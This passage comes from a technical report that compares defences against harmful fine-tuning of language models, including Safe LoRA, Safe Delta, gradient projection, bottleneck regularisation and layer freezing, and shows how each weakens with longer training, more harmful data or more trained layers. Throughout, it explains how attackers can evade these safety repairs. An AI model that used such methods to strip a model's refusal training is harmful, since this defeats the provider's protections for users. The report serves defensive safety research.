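Safe Delta does take the size of the update into account. If its estimate of safety loss is quadratic, like the pruning formula given earlier, making the update 3.45 times as large multiplies the estimate by about 11.9. Suppose the limit is 5, the whole update after one epoch has an estimated safety loss of 10, and every individual change contributes equally. Safe Delta would keep half of the changes. After eight epochs the estimate for the whole update would be 119, and Safe Delta would keep about one change in 24. The estimated safety loss stays within the limit, but the user loses most of what the extra training achieved, so task performance may suffer before safety does.

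Kim and colleagues measured low maths accuracy with Safe Delta after three epochs, one direct result that fits this prediction. But they used only one training length, so the result doesn't show whether Safe Delta would have kept more of the gain from a shorter run.

The growing error in the quadratic estimate could also put safety at risk. The largest term the estimate leaves out normally grows with the cube of the update's size, so here it would grow by a factor of 41. If that term was a tenth of the estimate after one epoch, it would be about a third after eight. A limit that held on short runs could then allow more damage than the provider intended.

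Training-time projections like SafeGrad's have a different weakness, because a step at right angles to the safety gradient leaves the safety loss unchanged only to first order. Suppose the safety loss is bowl-shaped, ½(x² + y²), and training starts at a distance of 1 from the bottom, where the loss is 0.5. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to the gradient ends slightly further out, which raises the loss by 0.005. Each further step adds the same amount, so after 100 steps the loss has doubled to 1, although the first-order estimate of the change is zero at every step. Covering the same distance in 200 steps of half the length would halve the rise.

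Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give a bound on this drift for their own gradient projection. Let η be the learning rate, T the number of steps and σ² the variance of the task gradient between batches. Let K_s and K_u be upper limits on the curvature of the safety and task losses. The expected rise in safety loss is then at most

K_s η × (fall in task loss) + ½ K_s K_u η³ T σ².

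The part that depends on the task loss stops growing once the model has learned the task, but the part that contains T grows with every step.

The proof seems to understate the effect of noise. It bounds the average task gradient but then applies that bound to the gradient of a single batch, whose expected square can be larger by up to σ². Accounting for this difference adds another term, ½K_s η² T σ², which is at least as large as the existing noise term because the proof requires η ≤ 1/K_u. Even after the task loss levels off, differences between batches still move the weights, so the safety loss can keep drifting. SafeGrad can counter some of this drift because it also adds a safety gradient at every step.

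### A repair tested from one to eight epochs

Among the results covered so far, the AGNEWS experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest to directly testing Safe LoRA at different training lengths. Safe LoRA's rate of unsafe answers roughly tripled when the dataset became five times as large. With the same number of epochs, a dataset that size means five times as many training steps, but also five times as many harmful examples. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of longer training from that of more varied harmful data.

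Lee and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied only the number of epochs. Their evidence is related rather than direct, because they tested a simpler repair than Safe LoRA. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

ordered from the largest singular value, σ₁, to the smallest. A LoRA update of rank 16 has 16 such pieces. The repair deletes the largest two in each matrix and keeps the rest. It needs neither the base model nor any safety examples.

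The repair worked well after short training runs. Lee and colleagues trained four models for three epochs, adapting only the attention matrices. Wherever the attack had succeeded, removing the top two directions brought the refusal rate back up to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random directions never raised it above 26%, but random directions also contain less of the update, so part of the difference may come from removing less of it. In a set of 12 runs, the repaired models also refused fewer harmless prompts than the original models did (0.8% compared with 3.5%).

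The results were much worse after longer training. For the epoch sweep on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues adapted all seven weight matrices in each layer and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table shows how the update and the repair changed. The "norm left" column was calculated for this report from the two columns before it, and is approximate because those columns are averages over many matrices.

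| Epochs | Update norm | Share of energy in top two directions | Norm left after removal | Refusal after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 50.4% | 0.14 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.323 | 54.8% | 0.22 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.465 | 59.0% | 0.30 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.614 | 60.1% | 0.39 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.697 | 60.5% | 0.44 | 34% |

The repair removed a growing share of the update, but the amount left behind tripled. Between three and eight epochs, the share in the top two directions hardly changed, while the norm rose by half and refusal after the repair fell by more than half. This matches the derivation for Safe LoRA, in which a repair that removes a fixed proportion of the update leaves more of it in place as training continues. These figures are averages, and individual runs varied widely. After five epochs, refusal ranged from 26% with one seed to 66% with another.

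Refusal after the repair depends on how the harmful change is distributed as well as how much of it remains. Lee and colleagues trained attacks with an added penalty that spread the update almost evenly over its 16 directions. These updates had a norm of only about 0.23, and removing the top two directions would have left about 0.21, roughly the same remainder as after two epochs of ordinary training. But refusal after the repair was zero, compared with 79% in the two-epoch runs.

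Lee and colleagues tried to predict when a repair would fail from how evenly each update was spread over its directions. They set the detection threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes. The detector caught the three attacks that deliberately spread their updates but missed 11 other failures, ten of which were ordinary fine-tunes. Like Safe LoRA's cosine, its score does not depend on the size of the update.

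### More harm at the same distance

The size of the weight change would not have been a reliable warning sign either. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of Safe Delta, trained a model on harmful examples while tightly limiting its distance from the aligned weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Training on a harmless task moved the weights by more than 2, so by this measure the harmless model would have looked more suspicious than the harmful one.

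Limiting the distance confines the weights to a ball around the aligned model. In a space with billions of dimensions, the optimiser can still move a long way around the surface of that ball. With enough steps, it reached weights that were far more harmful at the same distance from the aligned model.

This experiment is related evidence for Safe LoRA, which doesn't limit how far the weights move, but it is more relevant to AsFT, whose penalty can amount to a penalty on the update's size alone. Such a penalty would eventually stop the weights from moving further, but the experiment shows that the model could keep becoming less safe.

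Lu, Sha and colleagues found the same pattern when they limited the change in the model's internal activations instead. Between steps 120 and 480, the activations stayed about the same distance from the aligned model's, while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%.

Lu, Sha and colleagues also tested whether the attack depends on the direction of the update. They gave each matrix a rank-1 update, BAᵀ, drew A at random and froze it, and trained only B on harmful data. The attack succeeded in every trial. They conclude that harmful directions exist throughout the weight space, so a defence that blocks a few of them leaves many others open.

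The experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion. A determines which inputs the update responds to, and B determines what it adds to the output. Training could still change B freely in every matrix, so the experiment shows only that an attacker doesn't need particular input directions. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA both restrict the output side, so testing whether an attacker can get round them would require training under that restriction.

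### Gradient projection and four other defences over many epochs

Zhang and colleagues call their gradient projection method safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). Like SafeGrad, it computes a task gradient and a safety gradient at each step and applies the projection only when their dot product is negative. The safety gradient comes from a single example, a request to bypass safety checks paired with a refusal.

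When the gradients conflict, SPF arranges each one as a matrix for every block of weights. With U for the top k left singular vectors of the safety gradient's matrix, it replaces the task gradient G with

G − UUᵀG.

SafeGrad removes one direction from the gradient of the whole model. SPF is more restrictive because it removes k output directions from each matrix, but it never adds a safety gradient. Zhang and colleagues found that a k of 10 to 20 worked best and that maths accuracy fell noticeably at k = 100 or more.

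A small k also leaves some of the conflict in place. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 10 directions contained 85% of the safety gradient's energy. The other 15% is about 39% of the gradient's length, and the task gradient can still have a component along it. A projected step can therefore reduce safety even to first order. The theoretical bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes an ideal projection.

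The reported results are still strong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5% before training. After five epochs on 100 harmful examples, its ASR was 1.9% with SPF and 95.5% without it. Mistral and Qwen also ended close to their starting rates with SPF. After five epochs of maths training, Llama scored 84.7% with SPF and 84.9% without a defence.

Zhang and colleagues report that with more epochs, ASR approached zero on harmful, maths and coding data, while Llama's maths accuracy stayed above 84%. They attribute the improvement to SPF applying a task gradient in full when it agrees with the safety gradient. This explanation is more plausible for maths data than for purely harmful examples, which train the model strongly against refusal. Mistral's ASR was still 24.0% after five epochs of harmful training, about the same as its initial 23.6%, so any fall to near zero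 must have come later. The experiments measured task accuracy and general knowledge but not over-refusal, which could also produce a very low ASR.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four defences that use safety data during training:

- SafeTune mixes safety examples into the user's data, as SafeInstr does.
- Lisa alternates between the user's data and safety data, and keeps the weights close together as it switches.
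- BackdoorAlign is the trigger-based method described earlier as Backdoor Enhanced Alignment.
- DeepAlign limits changes to the model's first few output tokens.

The table shows ASR for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 1.5%.

| Training data | Defence | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | None | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| | SafeTune | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
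| | Lisa | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| | BackdoorAlign | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
| | DeepAlign | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |
| School maths | None | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| | SafeTune | 4.5% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| | Lisa | 4.2% | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| | BackdoorAlign | 3.4% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| | DeepAlign | 2.9% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

All four defences weakened with each increase in training length, on Mistral and Qwen as well as on Llama. BackdoorAlign appears to succeed after five epochs of harmful training but partially fail after 20, so testing at only one training length could support either conclusion. However, none of the four is a projection method, so this is again indirect evidence about Safe LoRA and Safe Delta.

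*Safety Anchor* offers some independent support for these figures. Lu, Sha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs on mixtures that were 10% harmful. Averaged over four tasks, the share of harmful answers was 52.5% with Lisa and 25.1% with DeepAlign. Both are close to the 20-epoch results in the table, even though the harmful data, judges and learning rates differed.

The results for maths are harder to generalise because two studies that both used GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that safety kept falling for 20 epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues usually saw it recover after an early fall, so longer training on harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe. The two groups used different training recipes and different harmful requests, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

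### Defences that act before the attacker

The broadest test of longer training covers defences for models with released weights. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined methods that developers apply before release to make refusal harder to remove. Some train the model to keep refusing when its weights or activations change slightly. Others simulate a short attack and train the model to withstand it, or try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability.

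Zloczower and colleagues applied six of these defences to four models and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. After three epochs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

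Zephyr-7B held up much better when defended with VAA, which concentrates on the safety examples the model handles worst. Its score stayed at or below 0.069 throughout. But at release, the defended model answered only 42.5% of general-knowledge and reasoning questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. Some of its apparent safety may therefore come from being less able to give any useful answer. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that an attack longer than three epochs might still succeed. They ran each attack with only one random seed.

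These results don't automatically transfer to Safe LoRA or Safe Delta, because a fine-tuning provider applies those defences after the user has finished training. The provider can then examine the final update, strengthen the repair if the model fails a safety test, or refuse to deploy the model. A developer who releases weights has to choose a defence beforehand, and an attacker can then train for as long as it takes to defeat it.

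A provider that fixes the settings beforehand gives up much of that advantage. If it chooses τ or K from runs of one or two epochs and applies the same value to every job, a user who trains for 20 epochs is in a similar position to the attacker in these tests.

### Two defences that report stability

Lu, Sha and colleagues argue that a defence can survive long training if it constrains the right part of the model. A language model scores each possible next token t by taking the dot product of its final hidden state h with a fixed vector w_t for that token. Any change inside the model has to alter h before it can alter this score. Their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), therefore tries to keep h the same on a few harmful prompts, called anchors:

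L = L_task + λ × average of ‖h(x′) − h_aligned(x′)‖²,

where x′ is an anchor and h is the hidden state at its last token. The provider records the aligned model's hidden states before training and adds the penalty at every step.

In the main experiments, Lu, Sha and colleagues used eight anchors and trained for 20 epochs on mixtures that were 10% harmful. SBR reduced the average share of harmful answers from 70.7% to 5.7%. Average task performance was 78.2%, compared with 78.1% for undefended training, and training took only 7% longer. With a single anchor, about 6% of answers were still harmful. In a separate test, the protection lasted for 50 epochs, while the share of harmful answers exceeded 30% within 10 epochs under the existing defences used for comparison.

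The penalty worked much better at the final layer than at earlier ones. With the penalty at layer 2 of 32, 76.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 55.9% at layer 30 and 5.8% at the final layer. This is probably because training can use any layers after the constraint to rebuild the harmful behaviour. SaLoRA may have the same weakness, since it restricts what each adapter can write but leaves later layers free to respond to changes in their inputs.

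Even at the final layer, the constraint covers only the first token of a reply. If the hidden state h matches exactly at the last token of a prompt, the model gives the same probabilities for that first token. Later tokens depend on other hidden states, which the penalty doesn't measure. An attacker could try to train a model that begins with a refusal and then complies, or could supply the opening words of a compliant answer when using the model. The main experiments don't test for over-refusal.

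A strong task gradient can outweigh a fixed-strength penalty like AsFT's. In its general form, adaptive regularisation instead increases the penalty when training appears to be making the model unsafe and relaxes it otherwise. In a reported test, ASR stayed near its starting level after 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples. But as with Safe LoRA's tests on purely harmful data, a method could pass this test by preventing nearly all learning. Testing on a mixture of useful and harmful examples would show whether the model can still learn its task over 20 epochs.

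Both SBR and adaptive regularisation change the training process, so neither shows that a repair like Safe LoRA would work on an update from a long run. It is also hard to tell how demanding "20 epochs" is. The table compares the tests in this section using their reported batch sizes and approximate numbers of steps. The last column counts every repetition of a harmful example.

| Test | Training data | Steps | Learning rate | Harmful examples seen |
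|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 100 harmful, 8 epochs | 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 800 |
| Zhang and colleagues, harmful data | 100 harmful, 20 epochs | 40 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, maths | 7,473 harmless, 20 epochs | 2,340 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| *Safety Anchor*, main test | 900 harmless and 100 harmful, 20 epochs | 640 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 9,000 harmful, 3 epochs | 3,375 | up to 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 27,000 |

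The attack with the fewest epochs ran for by far the most steps. Twenty epochs on 100 harmful examples took about 40 steps, because each batch contained 64 examples. SBR's main test showed the model 2,000 harmful examples at a low learning rate, and the test of adaptive regularisation showed it 6,000. Zloczower and colleagues used 27,000, at up to ten times SBR's learning rate, so these tests do not show that either defence could withstand an attack of that size. However, a provider that runs the training can limit the steps and the learning rate, and its defence then only needs to withstand the largest job it accepts.

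## What happens when the data or the trained layers change

Two users who train for the same number of steps can still produce very different updates if one dataset contains five harmful examples and the other five hundred, or if one user trains two matrices in each layer and the other trains all of them. A provider that tunes a defence on one kind of fine-tuning job needs to know how well it works on others.

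### More harmful examples

In an appendix, Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on Llama-2 with dialogue data containing three different harmful fractions, and they projected more matrices as the fraction rose. Each table entry gives the result without a defence, then with Safe LoRA.

| Harmful fraction | Matrices projected | ASR | Average harmfulness | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 of 64 | 18.18% → 12% | 1.533 → 1.301 | 46.19% → 49.67% |
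| 30% | 18 of 64 | 66.67% → 8.79% | 3.460 → 1.233 | 50.19% → 48.92% |
| 50% | 34 of 64 | 80.91% → 10.30% | 3.915 → 1.312 | 48.24% → 49.71% |

Safe LoRA ended at about the same level of safety each time, although the undefended model became much more harmful. But the number of projected matrices also changed with the harmful fraction, so the test doesn't show what would have happened at 50% if Hsu and colleagues had still projected only seven, as a provider might after tuning the method on cleaner data. They also don't say how they arrived at 18 and 34. If a fixed threshold selected the additional matrices, Safe LoRA can adapt to harmful data that the provider hasn't noticed. If they chose the numbers because they knew the harmful fraction, a provider without that knowledge couldn't do the same.

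ROUGE-1 was about as high with 34 matrices projected as with seven, but those runs used different data, so the extra projections may still have lowered the score. When Hsu and colleagues varied only the number of projected matrices, as described earlier, projecting more generally lowered the task score. A provider that projects more matrices as a precaution will probably lose some task performance.

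The 10% row also shows how much these results vary between runs. The main experiment used almost the same mixture (100 harmful examples and 1,000 dialogues), but its undefended ASR was 45.45%, compared with 18.18% in this row. Safe LoRA removed about 86% of the rise in ASR in the main experiment but only about 41% in this row.

Lee and colleagues saw a similar need for stronger repair when they removed the largest singular directions from updates to Llama-3.1-8B. With 5 harmful examples in 100, deleting one direction per matrix was enough in two of three runs. With 35 in 100, two runs needed two deletions and the third needed four. The statistics they computed from the updates barely changed, so a provider couldn't have used them to choose how many directions to delete.

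### Defences that weaken as the harmful fraction rises

Yi and colleagues ran a clearer test by keeping each defence's settings fixed. They trained Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples from the sentiment dataset SST2, replacing between 5% and 25% of them with harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. PTST trains the model without a safety prompt and adds the prompt when the model answers users.

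| Defence | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 5.0 | 11.1 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 22.5 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

SafeInstr did slightly better than SafeGrad at 5%, but left nine times as many unsafe answers at 25%. The undefended model's score hardly changed between 10% and 25%, so a provider could not have told from it that the data had become much harder to defend against.

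This may be partly because harmful examples came to outnumber the safety examples. SafeInstr always had 100 safety examples, against 50 harmful ones at the lowest fraction and 250 at the highest. But PTST also weakened, and it uses no safety examples, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The fraction of harmful data also determined whether longer training affected safety. With 5% harmful data, the safety of models defended by SafeInstr and Lisa stayed roughly constant throughout training, but with 25% it declined steadily. A provider that tests a defence over many epochs on nearly clean data could therefore wrongly conclude that training length doesn't affect it.

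Yi and colleagues attribute the weakening to conflict between the user's gradient and the safety gradient. The average cosine between them fell from 0.02 on harmless data to −0.16 on purely harmful data, so the conflict grew but remained small.

None of the defences in this comparison projects a finished update, so the results don't show how Safe LoRA or Safe Delta would perform. The results also depend on the model. Averaged over the five fractions, Backdoor Enhanced Alignment left 6.04% of answers unsafe on Llama-3-8B and 42.14% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

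### Training more matrices, or at a higher learning rate

Each layer of a Llama model has seven large weight matrices, four in the attention block (query, key, value and output) and three in the feed-forward block (gate, up and down). Hsu and colleagues put LoRA adapters only on the query and value matrices, so most of their evidence for Safe LoRA comes from updates to two of the seven. Other training setups adapt far more of the model. For example, the defence Vaccine adapts all seven matrices by default.

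Lee and colleagues measured how the choice of trained matrices affects their singular-direction repair. Their measure, relative repair, is the refusal rate after the repair divided by the original model's refusal rate. After three epochs on 100 harmful examples, relative repair on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.99 when they trained only the attention matrices and 0.74 when they trained all seven matrices. This drop occurred without any attempt to evade the repair. Training all seven roughly triples the number of trainable parameters in this model, but the repair still removes only two directions from each matrix, so more of the harmful change may survive.

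Lee and colleagues also tested a projection similar to Safe LoRA, with a differently scaled operator and a threshold of 0.7. It restored refusal rates to between 52% and 80% after five epochs of training on all seven matrices, but only to between 6% and 12% after three epochs on the attention matrices. A provider therefore can't assume that the narrowest adapter is the safest, and has to test the threshold on each set of matrices that users may train.

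There is less evidence about learning rates. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-3 on Alpaca, a higher rate damaged safety more, but it also made the model so much worse at its task that they considered that rate unrealistic for an ordinary user. They did not test Safe LoRA at several learning rates on the same data.

The learning rate's effect on the update is easier to predict. An optimiser like AdamW changes each trained weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. One hundred steps at 10⁻³, the rate Hsu and colleagues used for harmful data on Llama-3, can therefore move the adapter's weights up to 20 times as far as 100 steps at the 5 × 10⁻⁵ they used on Llama-2. If a defence removes a fixed proportion of the update, raising the learning rate could do the same harm as training for longer, even when the provider limits the number of epochs.

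### Freezing the layers that seem to matter for safety

A provider can freeze some layers during the user's training instead of correcting the update. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They are a different group from the developers of SaLoRA.

SPPFT first looks for the layers where an aligned model starts to process harmful and harmless requests differently. Li, Yao and colleagues ran 100 requests of each kind through the model and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt in each layer. They then compared the activations for random pairs of requests. In the early layers, a harmless and a harmful request were about as similar as two harmless ones. A gap between the two kinds of pair opened somewhere in the middle of the network, widened over several layers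 and levelled off.

To refine this rough range, they multiplied the weights in a candidate range by a number slightly above or below 1 and measured how the model's refusals changed. Multiplying layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 cut the number of harmful requests it tended to answer from 29 to 9. They set the exact boundaries using refusals of harmless requests, a more sensitive measure. During fine-tuning, SPPFT freezes the layers in the final range and trains the rest.

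Li, Yao and colleagues report that this preserved safety much better than full fine-tuning, on both harmless and potentially harmful data, without reducing task performance. Freezing other layers did not have the same effect. However, Lee and colleagues point out that the tests used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which contains a hidden trigger, but not direct pairs of harmful requests and answers.

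Lee and colleagues ran that missing test on six models. They froze every layer from the first up to a boundary past the middle of the network, then trained LoRA adapters on the remaining layers with 100 harmful examples. They measured refusal by searching for refusal phrases in coherent answers, and also used Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge whether answers were unsafe. The ranges cover three random seeds.

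| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training | Refusal with freeze | Unsafe without freeze | Unsafe with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
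| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

The freeze did not improve refusal. The share of answers that Llama-Guard classified as unsafe did fall on every model, though only slightly on Llama. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network produced almost none of this reduction, so the position of the frozen layers mattered.

The two scorers disagree because many answers neither refused in standard words nor helped. The share of such answers rose from 7% to 30% with the freeze, and two thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal company data, one model repeated the request and added that it was illegal and unethical. A provider that measured only refusal would miss this benefit, but most models still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

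Lee and colleagues also froze the exact layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for four models, and used full fine-tuning, as SPPFT does. Refusal rates fell from more than 92% before training to between 0% and 19% after it. Freezing the published layers preserved refusal no better than freezing an equally wide range of layers elsewhere in the network.

### A few harmful examples

The freeze worked much better when the data contained fewer harmful examples. With five, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 5% without the freeze but stayed between 91% and 96% with it. With the freeze, the rate held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. At 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B kept a refusal rate of at least 95%, while Tulu and Qwen kept only part of theirs. On Yi, freezing layers at the other end of the network for comparison protected refusal almost as well, so the choice of layers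 may not have mattered for that model.

A customer's data would normally be mostly useful. Lee and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of 100 examples in total.

| Harmful examples in 100 | Refusal without freeze | Refusal with freeze | Unsafe without freeze | Unsafe with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
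| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

With five harmful examples, the freeze preserved most of the model's refusal, and the model still learned the task. Its loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to about 1.54, compared with about 1.49 without the freeze. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase. With 15 harmful examples, most of the protection was lost.

These results suggest that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the data. Five harmful examples left refusal largely intact whether they made up 5% of the dataset or all of it, while 15 removed most refusals even though they made up only 15%. A larger dataset could behave differently, because harmless examples might dilute the harm or add training steps. But a provider shouldn't treat 5% as a safe limit, because 5% of a 10,000-example dataset is 500 harmful examples, and these tests used at most 100.

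### Why restoring refusal in a layer doesn't protect it

Lee and colleagues chose their frozen layers with a more direct test than the one behind SPPFT. They ran the aligned model and a model damaged by harmful training on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's activations with the aligned model's, then let the damaged model's later layers finish the computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing activations in the early layers had no effect, but replacing them from about layer 15 onwards made the damaged model refuse again.

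It seems to follow that the damage lies at or below that layer, and that freezing everything up to it would prevent the damage. A small example shows why this fails. Suppose a model refuses whenever

s = 1 + a + b

is positive, where a is the change that fine-tuning makes in the lower layers and b the change in the upper ones. Harmful training without a freeze ends at a = −1.5 and b = −0.5, so s = −1 and the model complies. Restoring the lower layers sets a to zero, which gives s = 0.5, and the model refuses. The upper layers look harmless. But if the provider freezes the lower layers and the user trains on the same data, the training can reach s = −1 by moving b to −2.

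Restoring a layer shows which changes a finished training run relied on, but protecting that layer means training again, and the new run can rely on different changes. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in the real models. After they froze the first 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the training, refusal returned only when they restored the activations at layer 27 or 28. In the other five models, the recovery point also moved above the frozen boundary, by two to nine layers. The upper layers changed more than they had without the freeze, although the overall update was smaller.

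Freezing still more layers helped on some models. When Lee and colleagues left only the last layer trainable, OLMo-2-13B kept a refusal rate of at least 90% and OLMo-2-7B kept 66% to 73%. The rate was 13% or less on the other four models. Freezing this many layers also leaves the model little capacity to learn the user's task.

Another reason why protecting the layers that recognise harmful requests may not be enough is that harmful training doesn't seem to destroy this recognition. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the aligned model's activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to the damaged models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it still scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least 89% of the time. But the overall level of the scores had changed, so the original cut-off often no longer worked. A shift like this could also explain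 part of the fall in classifier accuracy that SaLoRA's developers took as evidence that fine-tuning had changed the safety features.

Base models, which have had no safety training, separated the same prompts almost as well as the aligned ones. Li, Yao and colleagues found no gap in base models and concluded that safety training creates the layers that recognise harmful requests. The two results are compatible if base models already distinguish harmful requests in a part of their activations too small to affect the overall similarity of two prompts. Safety training would then mainly teach the model to act on a distinction it can already make, and fine-tuning could undo that in any later layer.

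### Harmless data that resembles the safety data

Harmless datasets also differ in how much they damage safety. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes part of the difference to how similar the user's data is to the examples that taught the model to refuse.

Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own aligned models from the Llama-2 base models. They trained each one on 52,000 general dialogues plus a set of harmful requests with safe answers. For each user dataset, they chose the safety examples whose activations were most similar to it, chose the least similar ones, or chose at random. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on the user's data. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for models aligned with 5,000 safety examples, with Alpaca and SAMSum (a set of dialogue summaries) as the user datasets.

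| Model and user data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca with SafeInstr | 27.67 | 23.00 | 17.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.84 | 53.33 | 48.67 |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 80.33 | 76.33 | 70.00 |

Similar safety data gave a less safe model than dissimilar data in every row. The paper highlights a reduction of 10.33 points, which matches the last row. But the 13B models already differed before the user's training. On average, those with similar safety data gave 16.67% harmful answers, against 10.33% for those with dissimilar data, so some of the final gap may have been there from the start. The 7B models began almost level, so their smaller gaps are better evidence, and the gap of about ten points with SafeInstr is the most persuasive. Most scores are multiples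 of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 test requests. With that few requests, a gap of three to five points could arise by chance.

The effect also did not appear when the same researchers fine-tuned the 7B models on a dataset of 100 purely harmful examples. The model with dissimilar safety data ended slightly worse, at 69.67% against 67.00%. The amount of safety data usually mattered more than its similarity. After Alpaca training, 56.33% of the 7B model's answers were harmful if it had learned from 1,000 random safety examples, compared with 41.33% for 5,000 examples and 32.33% for all 7,774.

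Similarity within the user's own data may also matter. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless Alpaca examples that closely resembled one another, mostly requests for lists. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 56.33%, compared with 75% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. The researchers think that a narrow dataset makes the model overfit and lose its earlier training. A hospital's discharge summaries are also very uniform, so they may not be safe to train on even though they are harmless. Uniform data doesn't always do this much damage. In the original Safe LoRA tests, training on dialogue summaries alone raised Llama-2's ASR to only 9.70%.

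None of these experiments included a projection, but the algebra suggests what to expect. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of products δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error at its output. If two datasets produce similar inputs, their updates respond to similar input directions. Safe LoRA multiplies the update from the output side, so its cosine test doesn't directly measure this overlap and could miss it. A null-space method like GuardSpace acts on the input side. If the user's inputs resembled those from the safety prompts, it would block much of the training and could reduce task performance.

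The researchers suggest that a provider compare a customer's data with the safety data of several candidate models, then fine-tune the model whose safety data is least similar. Only a provider with access to the safety data can do this, and that is usually the company that trained the models.

### Accidental contamination and deliberate harm

The company with scraped customer chats includes harmful examples by accident, and the provider can remove some of them before training. Suppose the data contains 100 harmful examples. A filter that catches 95 leaves five, and with five, freezing preserved most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusal. A filter that catches half leaves 50, well above the number at which freezing had stopped working. The GPT-4 judge that Qi and colleagues tested would have caught enough of the harmful examples, but OpenAI's moderation tool at the time would not have.

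A user who intends harm chooses the number of harmful examples, so a defence that works only below some limit offers little protection. For this reason, Lee and colleagues recommend freezing only for accidental contamination. They suggest that developers report the range where a defence helps and the number of harmful examples at which it fails. They also found that users who train with a defence in mind can defeat some of these repairs.

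The same limit applies to a provider's own choice of settings. A provider that projects seven matrices because its typical customer has nearly clean data is defending against accidental harm. To protect against deliberate misuse, it would have to set the defence for the most harmful dataset it might receive, and accept any resulting loss of model performance for customers whose data is clean.

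## Checking that a projection does more than shrink the update

If a model refuses again after a projection, the projection may have removed the harmful part of the update, or it may have removed most of the update, useful and harmful alike. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters to the user, who wants to keep what the model learned in training, and to the provider, who could get the second result by multiplying the whole update by a small number, without a base model or any theory of which weights matter for safety.

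### Two controls

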